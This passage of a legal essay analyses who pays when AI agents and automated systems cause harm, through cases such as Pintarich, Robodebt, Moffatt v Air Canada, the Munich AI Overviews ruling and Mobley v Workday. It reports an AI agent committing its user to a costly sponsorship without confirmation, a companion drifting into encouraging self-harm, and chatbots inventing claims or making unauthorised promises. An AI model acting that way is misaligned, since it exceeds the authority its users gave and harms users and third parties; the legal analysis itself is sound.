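That principle suggests comparing the agent with a careful clerk, who would have checked before replacing the landlord's files. On that basis the council pays. But Ayres and Balkin do not apply the comparison consistently. When a language model generates false claims that a real person committed crimes, they liken it to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and would hold its designers liable only if the designers were negligent. Under that approach, which amounts to ordinary negligence law,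 a careful council could escape liability for an agent's mistake that no careful clerk would make. The landlord would not have the protection he has against a human clerk's mistakes.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the comparison with a human, raising concerns about AI agents doing things that "would be illegal if performed by humans". The comparison works well for clerical tasks but is harder to apply where machines and people fail in different ways. A system that reads scans might find more tumours than any radiologist and still miss one that a student would have noticed. A court that considered only that scan would judge the reading careless, even though the system's record over the year was better than any doctor's.

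When deciding compensation, the court should probably consider only the missed scan. An employee's good record does not excuse her employer from paying when she injures someone. This rule would not necessarily discourage hospitals from using safer systems, because a system that makes fewer mistakes should also produce fewer claims. However, the standard for human radiologists may rise. The Taskforce thinks a radiologist could be negligent for failing to use an effective AI system. Once all careful radiologists use one, comparing a system with a careful human will partly mean comparing it with other AI systems.

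### An AI agent's departure from its task

Yao asks how far the agent departed from what its user wanted. In one of the paper's examples, a man told an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

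Yao would have the court examine the agent's log for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to the user's goal. The court would also check whether the agent had permission for the act and whether it took a risky step without asking for confirmation. The sponsorship was a way to get into Davos, so the agent was still working on its task. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor who chose his own method. The loss might then fall on the developer, tool provider or deployer for letting the agent make such commitments, although a user who knowingly gave it unlimited authority could share the blame.

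An agent is on a "computational frolic" when it starts pursuing an aim nobody gave it. Yao's example is an AI companion that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to harm himself. In such a case, the user is not responsible for what the agent did. The developer is strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for designing a system that could drift so far unchecked.

The analogy is imperfect. A van driver on a frolic is serving his own purposes, and the cyclist he hits can sue him. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so someone else has to pay when the user's responsibility ends. Yao chooses the developer, which may be good policy but does not follow from the law on frolics. The analogy would also give a business a better defence the further its agent strayed from its task. That would fit awkwardly with California law, which bars defendants from relying on an AI system's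 autonomy as a defence in itself.

Under the English close connection test, an AI agent would rarely count as being on a "frolic" of its own, outside the work it was given. Morrisons was not liable for the payroll leak because the auditor responsible wanted to hurt the company, and an AI agent is unlikely to have such a motive. An agent that overwrites files while uploading a form looks more like an employee doing an authorised job carelessly, and employers have long been liable for that.

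The comparison with contractors is more troubling, because every AI agent chooses at least some of its own methods. If that made it a contractor, users would rarely be liable for the harm their agents caused. Unlike the doctor in *Barclays Bank*, who had his own business and could be sued, an AI agent has no business, money or insurance. Yao allows claims against deployers, so a council that set its agent's permissions might still be liable, but for equipping the agent rather than as its employer.

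The paper's most useful proposal is a set of duties for developers, which Yao calls the "Reasonable Agent" standard. An agent would have to get confirmation before any high-risk action, reveal its uncertainty, check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal, and leave a log that nobody could secretly alter. If the log was missing or incomplete, the court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled it. A judge could check for these features more easily than decide whether a model had behaved reasonably. Yao accepts that users may come to confirm everything out of habit, and that the framework still needs testing against real judgments.

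### Careless choices, tests and supervision

Without vicarious liability for the agent itself, the landlord would have to show that people at the council were careless in choosing, testing or supervising it. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the Taskforce expects courts to consider how the system was tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. The landlord could argue that the council should never have let an untested agent change files on someone else's computer. He would also have to persuade the court that losing data counts as damage to property, because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss.

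The agent's autonomy would not necessarily protect the council. The Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose deliberate act does not usually relieve a careless adult of responsibility. It treats deliberate misuse by an outsider differently. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that an AI developer or deployer may have a defence when a criminal misuses its system, just as the maker of a knife is not generally liable for a stabbing. The defence is weaker if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards.

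Proving carelessness is difficult when the evidence is on the defendant's servers. Mandagere describes two ways courts could help. An expert might reconstruct what happened by experiment, for example by running the agent again with the same form, if the supplier still has the same version. If the defendant should have kept records and did not, a court may view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The Court of Appeal took that approach in *Keefe* (2010), where a shipping company had failed to measure the noise its crew worked in.

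Causation may also be easier to prove when several organisations contribute to one harm. The Taskforce imagines two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other using an AI system, that negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution past a harmful threshold. Each plant may be liable for materially contributing to the damage, even if the claimant cannot show that either release alone would have caused it. The same reasoning could apply if AI agents from several businesses together overloaded a stranger's website, but the claimant would still have to prove that each business was negligent.

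If nobody was careless and no other rule applies, the landlord bears the loss. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

### Defective software

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software that is not part of a physical object. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) suggests that a chatbot consulted by a doctor may fall outside the Act, while radiology equipment with built-in AI might fall within it. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product.

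The European Union has already revised its Product Liability Directive to expressly include software, and therefore AI systems. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so. Mishcon de Reya notes that the EU dropped its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive.

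The new rules would greatly help someone physically injured by a defective AI system, but they would not help the landlord, even if he lived in an EU country, because the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so if a council chose a sound product for a job it was not designed to do, the claimant would still need to prove that the council had been negligent.

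### An unidentified employee or no employee at all

Vicarious liability often has an advantage over these alternatives because the claimant need not identify the individual at fault. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a man was treated in hospital for two stiff fingers and was left with four. He could not say which of the doctors or nurses had been careless, but the hospital had to pay because it was responsible for all of them. The landlord could likewise recover from the council without knowing which clerk had overwritten his records.

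The rule therefore helps claimants reach a defendant who can pay, but it does little to establish why the harm happened. The council's insurer could settle the claim before anybody discovered why the files had disappeared. A higher premium might lead the council to investigate, and a contested trial might force it to disclose documents, but liability for damages does not itself oblige the council to explain the loss or repair the system.

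The claimant's freedom to sue without naming the wrongdoer also becomes less useful when people and AI agents share the work. Suppose two caseworkers and an AI agent had access to the landlord's computer that night, and the council kept no log. If one caseworker carelessly overwrote the records, the council is vicariously liable. If the agent did it, the landlord must prove that somebody was negligent in deploying or supervising it. He has to prove his case but cannot tell which happened, so the missing log may save the council from paying. A court could use the approach in *Keefe* to remove that advantage, but it would first have to find that the council had a duty to keep the log.

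## Government cases: automated tax and welfare decisions

Governments were using computers to issue demands and decide claims long before AI agents existed. Three disputes, two about tax and one about welfare, show what happened when people asked whose decisions these were. All the systems followed fixed rules that a programmer could have written out on paper, so their results were easier to explain than an AI agent's would be. The disputes are also a poor guide to how often automation fails, since they became known only because something had gone wrong or somebody had sued.

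### The letter in Pintarich

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, handled the request and spoke to Pintarich by phone. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would be "all over and done with", and he asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

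Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent a letter that he never read. It carried the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation who had no known part in the case. The office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. The bank lent Pintarich the money because of the letter, and he paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter by mistake and that he still owed more than $360,000, though it eventually cancelled part of the interest.

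Pintarich sued, and in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia read the letter as he had, as an offer to settle the whole debt. He still lost, two to one. To win, he had to show that somebody had used the statutory power to cancel interest. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that using this power required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

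The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up would not happen very often. At the hearing, the court asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue instead that the letter formed a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. He did, but the judges refused permission because he had not raised these arguments at the trial, when the office could have called evidence to answer them. Another taxpayer could still make these arguments.

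Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether sending the letter was within the office's normal practice, and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He reasoned that an official who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking has still made the decision in the letter, and that Celantano was in the same position. A court's order is also a decision even when its wording is not what the judge intended. He thought the expectation that a decision involves human thought might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He was also concerned about the bank, which might not have lent the money without the letter.

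Kerr's approach suits AI agents better. The majority's test is tolerable if mistakes are rare and an official can testify about their intentions. But when an AI agent writes to thousands of people and no official considers their cases, no human has reached a conclusion in any of them. An agency could then honour the letters that suited it and disown the others. Huggins argues in *Addressing Disconnection* that the gap between the legal meaning of a decision and the way agencies now work limits people's ability to challenge the government in court. The majority left some room for change by accepting that their description of a decision might not apply to every kind of issue.

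The tax office had kept good records, and the court used Celantano's notes of his phone calls to work out almost exactly how the mistake had happened. The notes also helped the office show that he had not decided to cancel the interest, which helped it defeat the person who had relied on the mistake.

### What a deeming provision would have changed

The letter carried a Deputy Commissioner's name, and Celantano had legal authority to act in that name, but there was no decision to attribute. A provision like section 6A would probably not have helped, because it covers decisions made by a computer program. This program only combined the details Celantano entered with standard wording, and did not assess whether Pintarich deserved to have his interest cancelled. The broader wording in Australia's disability statute, which extends to notices, might have made the letter itself the Deputy Commissioner's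 act, but it would still have been an official notice of a decision that nobody had made.

The result would have been different if the office had authorised a program to decide requests like his and the program had granted his. A deeming provision would have made that the Deputy Commissioner's decision, even though no human had considered it. Both sides accepted that if the office had already cancelled the interest, it could not make a second, less generous decision in 2016.

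Even then he might not have been safe, because some newer Australian statutes let an official replace a program's decision with a better one. Legislators can defend that power as a way to help people whom a program wrongly refuses, but an agency could also use it to reverse a mistake that benefited someone. A statute could prevent this by protecting people who have already borrowed or spent money because of the decision.

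### Tax notices from no one in particular

British tax law requires a person to file a return after receiving a notice "given to him by an officer of the Board", an official of HMRC, the tax authority. In practice a computer selects the recipients. Nigel Rogers filed his return for 2015–16 late, and HMRC charged him three penalties totalling £1,300, according to Pinsent Masons. Craig Shaw received similar penalties. In 2018 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, cancelled both men's penalties because HMRC had not shown that a "flesh and blood" officer had given the notices. The tribunal pointed out that HMRC's sample notice had no signature and used "we" where an officer might have written "I".

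HMRC appealed successfully. In *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal held that an officer must have authorised the notice but that nobody had to identify the officer. Four HMRC officials had explained the process in witness statements. A team of officers set the criteria for who must file a return, and a computer searched HMRC's database for people who met them. Officers then checked a sample of 200 cases by hand, and a contractor posted the paper notices. The judges agreed with the taxpayers that this evidence did not show any particular officer deciding to send them a notice, but held that it was enough for officers to have set the criteria.

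This answer is sensible for a system with fixed criteria, because anyone who reads the criteria can tell whether Rogers met them. The officers had in effect decided his case in advance, along with everyone else's. The reasoning would be much weaker if they had told an AI agent to find people who probably ought to file a return. They would have authorised the search, but the agent would have decided who probably ought to file.

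Under the Upper Tribunal's test, HMRC still had to produce evidence if a taxpayer challenged an officer's involvement. Peter Marano raised such a challenge in a much larger case. He had failed to file a return for 2012–13, and in 2017 HMRC assessed him for £5.7 million in tax and added a late-filing penalty of £574,422. To prove that an officer had authorised the original notice, HMRC offered little more than a microfiche record and a computer entry. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that HMRC's staff must have programmed the computer, since the alternatives were that someone had hacked it or that artificial intelligence was running it. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation and would have ruled for Marano if Parliament had not changed the law.

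### Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020

The government had announced the change on 31 October 2019, less than three weeks before the Upper Tribunal heard the Rogers and Shaw appeal. Section 103 allows HMRC to do anything that tax legislation allows one of its officers to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same legal effect. It applies as if it had always been in force, except to taxpayers who had won on this point by 11 March 2020 and whose victories still stood. In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that HMRC no longer had to prove any officer's involvement, and Marano lost.

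An officer's name would not have helped Marano much, because there was no sign that any officer had considered him individually, and he knew which institution to appeal against. But taxpayers have lost a way to make HMRC explain itself. Rogers and Shaw's challenge led HMRC to describe its whole process, including how few cases its staff checked. After section 103, HMRC can answer the same challenge by showing that the notice came from HMRC. Taxpayers can still argue that the notice never arrived or that they had a reasonable excuse for filing late, but neither argument requires HMRC to show who set the criteria.

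The loss is small for a fixed £100 penalty that follows automatically from a missed deadline, but more serious where the law calls for judgement. Under section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, an officer sets certain penalties at the amount they consider correct or appropriate. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tribunal judge held that a computer could not do this in a human's place. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 now expressly covers these penalties. It also covers tasks that Parliament had reserved for a particular kind of officer, so HMRC need not prove that such an officer took part. In *Oladehinde*, by contrast, the deportation notices were valid partly because the inspectors who issued them were suitably senior.

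Section 103 also attributes the act less precisely than section 6A does, because it attributes it to a department with tens of thousands of staff rather than to a single office-holder whom a parliamentary committee could summon.

It is doubtful whether section 103 would cover an AI agent. Both sides in *Marano* agreed that HMRC's computers did not make decisions themselves, and Lady Justice Asplin wrote that the section "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". She said the court was not deciding whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. The section's wording seems wide enough to cover an AI agent, but HMRC would take a considerable risk by relying on it to let one choose whom to penalise.

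### How Robodebt calculated its debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on an investigation into six people connected with the scheme, describes how it worked. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the tax office held a figure for each person's yearly earnings. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used a program that divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

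Suppose a student earned $13,000 between July and December, then lost her job and lived on benefits until the end of June. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits. The program spread her $13,000 evenly over the tax year, at $500 a fortnight, and counted $6,500 as unreported earnings from her months on benefits. The department then asked her to prove otherwise. If she could not, perhaps because her old employer had closed, it demanded that she repay the benefits she would not have received if she had earned that money. Some demands covered benefits paid as far back as 2010–11.

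The averaging was unlawful because a person's entitlement depended on her actual earnings in each fortnight, which a yearly average cannot show. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. In November the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay a supposed debt. It later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to repay the money.

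SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* puts the amount wrongly taken at $721 million, from about 400,000 people. But when Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he said the government had collected about $751 million from 381,000 people, out of $1.76 billion it had claimed from 433,000.

Accounts differ on whether section 6A mattered. If the program decided that the student owed money, the section made that the Secretary's decision. On another view, the section was irrelevant, because under the statute she owed a debt only if the department had really overpaid her, and no program could create one by estimating her income. Staff also raised some debts themselves using the same averages. The demand was unlawful on either view, because neither the program nor an official had the right to average her income.

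The Secretary referred to in the section headed the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation and its policy. The separate Department of Human Services, under a different Secretary, designed and ran the program. An outsider trying to trace a debt would have found that one department was legally answerable for the decision while another controlled the computer.

### What officials and ministers knew

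A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023 that the Department of Social Services had known of the legal problem before the scheme began. Its lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, authorised officials to develop the idea. A Cabinet committee approved it the following month, based on a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal advice.

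The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about both omissions and had been central to drafting the proposal. It also criticised Morrison. Officials had told him in February that the scheme might need new legislation, but the final proposal indicated that it did not. The Royal Commission concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why. Morrison rejected the finding.

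After public complaints about the debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, began examining the scheme in January 2017. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. Her department later handed it over but said it concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that Wilson knew this was false. Officials withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was the same. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation, and it continued for more than two years.

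The government had records that would have exposed the fault, and the Ombudsman had asked about it. The investigation failed because the Ombudsman relied on the department it was investigating to supply the documents and explain them truthfully. If only the deployer held an AI agent's log, it could likewise withhold the log or misrepresent what it showed.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The claimants who won had their debts corrected, and the department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt did not learn of them.

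Courts could have ruled more broadly, but only once someone sued. Huggins notes that Australian courts cannot advise on what a statute means before a real dispute about somebody's rights arises, so no judge could have checked the program while officials were designing it. In *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) contrast Australia with the Netherlands, where in February 2020 a court struck down an entire automated system for detecting welfare fraud because it was incompatible with human rights. Australia has no federal human rights statute on which a court could base such a ruling.

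### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission made two recommendations about automated decisions. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It said that people affected by a decision should have a clear route to review, and that departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, when and how they use automation. Departments should also make their business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them. In recommendation 17.2, it proposed that a new or existing body monitor and audit automated systems, including for fairness and bias.

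Publication could have made a great difference to Robodebt, because a welfare lawyer who read that the department divided annual income by 26 would have seen the main flaw at once. An AI agent has no comparable formula to publish. An expert could find nothing wrong with an instruction to assess each claimant's income fairly, yet the agent might misread every tenth payslip. The auditor in recommendation 17.2 would therefore matter more for such systems, especially if it could test the agent on sample cases instead of relying on the department's description.

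The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023, but had not produced a framework when Chaney introduced her bill.

### Who answered for Robodebt

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a permanent federal body. Robertson's (2025) *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* records that in June 2024 the NACC announced it would not investigate, essentially because doing so would not add value in the public interest. The NACC later reversed this decision and began an investigation in April 2025, with a Deputy Commissioner in charge because the Commissioner had a conflict of interest. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the public learned that the six were Morrison and five officials only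 when the investigation's report appeared in March 2026.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corruption, including Catherine Halbert, although the Royal Commission had found that she too knowingly engaged in conduct that misled the Ombudsman or was meant to. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Both had made important admissions during the investigation, but prosecutors could not use these in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak. Compelling people to answer an inquiry's questions may therefore make it harder to punish them.

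Public service discipline reached more people. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times in all. It named two former heads of department, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Departments could demote or fine current staff but not former employees. Campbell, who had led Human Services when Robodebt began, had resigned from a later government post in 2023.

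Morrison, who had gone on to become prime minister, welcomed the corruption report and said, in a statement quoted in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, that he had relied on his department's advice and the advice was wrong. Ministers have to rely on officials for technical matters, and the finding that he was not corrupt is compatible with the earlier finding that he should have asked a question. But his defence shows how responsibility can diminish as it moves up a department. If officials can in turn say they relied on an AI agent's summary of the law, there will be one more step at which nobody feels obliged to check.

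The government compensated victims with public money. A class action settlement that Justice Murphy approved in 2021 gave them $112 million, with no admission of liability by the government. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. Victims thus received refunds and some compensation without having to prove which official was at fault. A critic quoted in The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) complained that the scheme's architects were "still sitting pretty".

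The Robodebt findings against Withnell, Wilson and the disciplined officials rested on what each had personally written, concealed or failed to do, not on the statute that attributed the program's decisions to the Secretary. That attribution gave claimants someone to appeal against, one debt at a time. Investigators needed compulsory powers and thousands of documents to establish what each official had done, and the corruption findings came eleven years after the Cabinet committee's approval. They could at least read the officials' emails and question them about what they had meant. If an AI agent had drafted the Cabinet proposal and left out the legal advice, investigators would have had to ask who instructed it, who read the draft and whether either person knew the advice was missing.

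## Company cases: attempts to blame the AI system

Companies have no equivalent of section 6A or the Carltona principle for what their software tells customers, but courts have often not needed one. In several recent cases, judges have treated an AI system's output as the company's own, sometimes in a sentence or two, without asking whether software can be a legal agent.

### Air Canada's chatbot

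On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site told Moffatt that bereaved relatives could get a reduced fare and could apply for it after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page with a policy that allowed no reductions after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets and applied six days later. An Air Canada employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

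In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". These words are Rivers's paraphrase, though they are often quoted as Air Canada's defence, and the airline may never have put it so boldly. Rivers called the submission remarkable and found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

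Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline had been careless as well as that the chatbot's statements were attributable to it. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although he knew almost nothing about how the chatbot worked. Air Canada had not told him what kind of system it was. The conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have followed a script. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

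The decision is well known, but it does not bind any court. Even under its reasoning, an airline that produced good testing records could accept that the chatbot's words were the airline's own and still deny that it had been careless. A contract claim, perhaps based on apparent authority, would not have depended on carelessness.

Moffatt also had a screenshot, which is an unusually good record of what happened. The tenant in the rent example has no screenshot of an AI agent misreading her payslip. When Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, Rivers assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.

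### Google's summaries in Munich

Moffatt had chosen to consult the chatbot, but in January 2026 a Munich publishing house discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results, were linking it to dubious practices in answers shown to other people. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of the publisher's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion read that the business was indeed known for such practices and was connected with companies that trapped customers in subscriptions. The first source cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

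The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter, with a copy by email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. By then they had found another summary much like the first.

On 28 May 2026 the Munich I Regional Court granted most of the interim injunction the applicants wanted (LG München I, 2026). German law distinguishes a direct interferer, whose own conduct causes the harm, from an indirect one, who contributes to it in some other way. An English translation of the judgment calls indirect interference "vicarious liability", but it has little to do with employers and employees. Courts have usually treated search engines as indirect interferers, which need to act only when someone alerts them to an obvious violation.

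The judges held that Google was a direct interferer. The overview used its own wording, organized the material under its own headings and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The judges attributed the results to Google because it had introduced the AI, offered it to the public and was the only one able to influence its algorithms. The publishers did not have to prove fault, because German law does not require it for an injunction. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) considered the falsehood ordinary and the legal theory much more unusual.

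Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared users who read only the summary to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher can be liable for a front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even if further reading would correct it. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. Google also said its system had since rewritten the text, but the court thought the false claims might return.

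The court's best argument was that if Google won, nobody would have to answer for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims, and Google would have to remove only obvious falsehoods. The judges left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained.

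Two of the publishers' claims failed, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. One concerned an alleged link to a debt collector. The court did not consider the allegation damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. The other claim concerned a statement that did not appear in either summary.

Google did not get the full benefit of being treated as the speaker. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but the court gave this one less weight because an algorithm produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction. Google might reasonably complain that the court treated the statement as Google's when it harmed the publisher, but as only partly Google's when Google relied on freedom of expression. Still, Lord Hoffmann's warning in *Meridian* applies here, and a company can be the right party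 to withdraw a statement it never believed.

If Google breaks the order, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and members of its management could face detention. Such threats are routine in German injunctions, but they make particular people responsible for the company's compliance. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google will appeal and regards the case as being about "specific and narrow errors". The decision is interim and comes from a court of first instance, so a higher court may disagree.

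Even if the ruling stands, it is hard to apply to deployers who use another company's AI. Google both built and deployed its system. In the rent example, the council introduced the AI agent, but the supplier or the model's developer has more influence over the algorithms, so the Munich court's reasons apply to different parties.

### Rulings in the operator's favour

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, a perfume company had sued because searches for imitations of its fragrances showed brand names and links to cheaper alternatives. The court regarded the overview as a new way of displaying search results. It thought Google had no "decisive influence" over the answers and that an average user would realise the AI was collecting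 information from other sites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses both decisions as early signs of an unsettled debate.

The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. The perfume company complained about trademarks and unfair competition, and the information in the overview was already on other websites, whereas the Munich summary contained claims that the AI had made up. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, thinks both courts applied the same principle, that a provider is liable for output that people understand as the provider's own statement. But the courts disagreed about what ordinary users understand and how much control Google has, and an appeal court will have to address both points. A Frankfurt court had accepted in 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but Google won because the summary in that case was not false.

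In the American case *Walters v OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 because the journalist had seen warnings that the system could be wrong and had not believed the claim, and because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent or that he had suffered any loss. OpenAI did not need to blame the software to win. The warnings helped OpenAI far more than the equivalent argument helped Google in Munich, partly because American defamation law protects speakers more strongly and partly because only one person had read the claim.

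In a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026, a user sued a chatbot's operator in the Hangzhou Internet Court and lost. The user had asked the chatbot about a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot itself express an intention to be bound. It also held that the promise did not count as the operator's, because the operator had not used the chatbot to make such offers and the user could not reasonably rely on one. The claim over the wrong information also failed, because the court required proof of fault and found that the company had warned users and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

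Even after the Hangzhou decision, a company can still be responsible for some of what its chatbot promises. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about flights and fares, and a customer had no reason to distrust it on that subject. In the Hangzhou case, no sensible user would think the operator had approved a general-purpose chatbot's bet of 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus. The UN Model Law would probably draw a similar line, because it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". The landlord's email is closer to the Air Canada case, since the council had set up its AI agent to deal with rent.

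All these disputes concerned words, which are comparatively easy to attribute. People who read an answer on an airline's website or at the top of Google's results usually assume it comes from the company. An AI agent that overwrites a stranger's files has no such audience, so a court can't decide whose act it was by asking how it looked to a reasonable reader.

### Mobley v Workday

Software that rejects job applications comes closer to acting. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

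The federal discrimination statutes Mobley relied on apply mainly to employers but also cover their agents. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 and let him amend it. That July she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that she thought Workday could be its customers' agent if they had delegated hiring functions to it. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which went beyond mechanically applying the employers' criteria. Lin also saw nothing in the statutes that distinguished delegating to an automated agent from delegating to a live human.

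In this theory the legal agent is Workday, not its software, so the usual objection to treating software as a legal agent does not arise. Ordinary agency law would place responsibility on the employers, as principals, but these statutes also make the agent directly liable, so the business that sold the tool can be held responsible. For someone with a hundred rejections, suing one supplier is far more practical than suing dozens of employers.

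The difficulty is showing control, because Workday's customers cannot inspect the rules its tools use to score people. Cheng-chi Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) replies that a right of control is enough, even if the principal seldom uses it. An employer can reconfigure or disable a feature, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. This is a fair reading of the *Restatement*, but almost any software customer can cancel, and that does not make a spreadsheet company its customers' agent. Chang therefore limits the theory to vendors that take a substantial part in the decision, which excludes, for example, a vendor that supplies a database with no scoring. Most developers of hiring agents would still be liable under this narrower theory.

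Federal policy has moved against such claims. In January 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April an executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. Chang argues that the agency theory still holds without the guidance because it depends on the word "agent" in the statutes, which courts should read in its common-law sense. Neither change repealed the statutes, so private claimants like Mobley can still sue.

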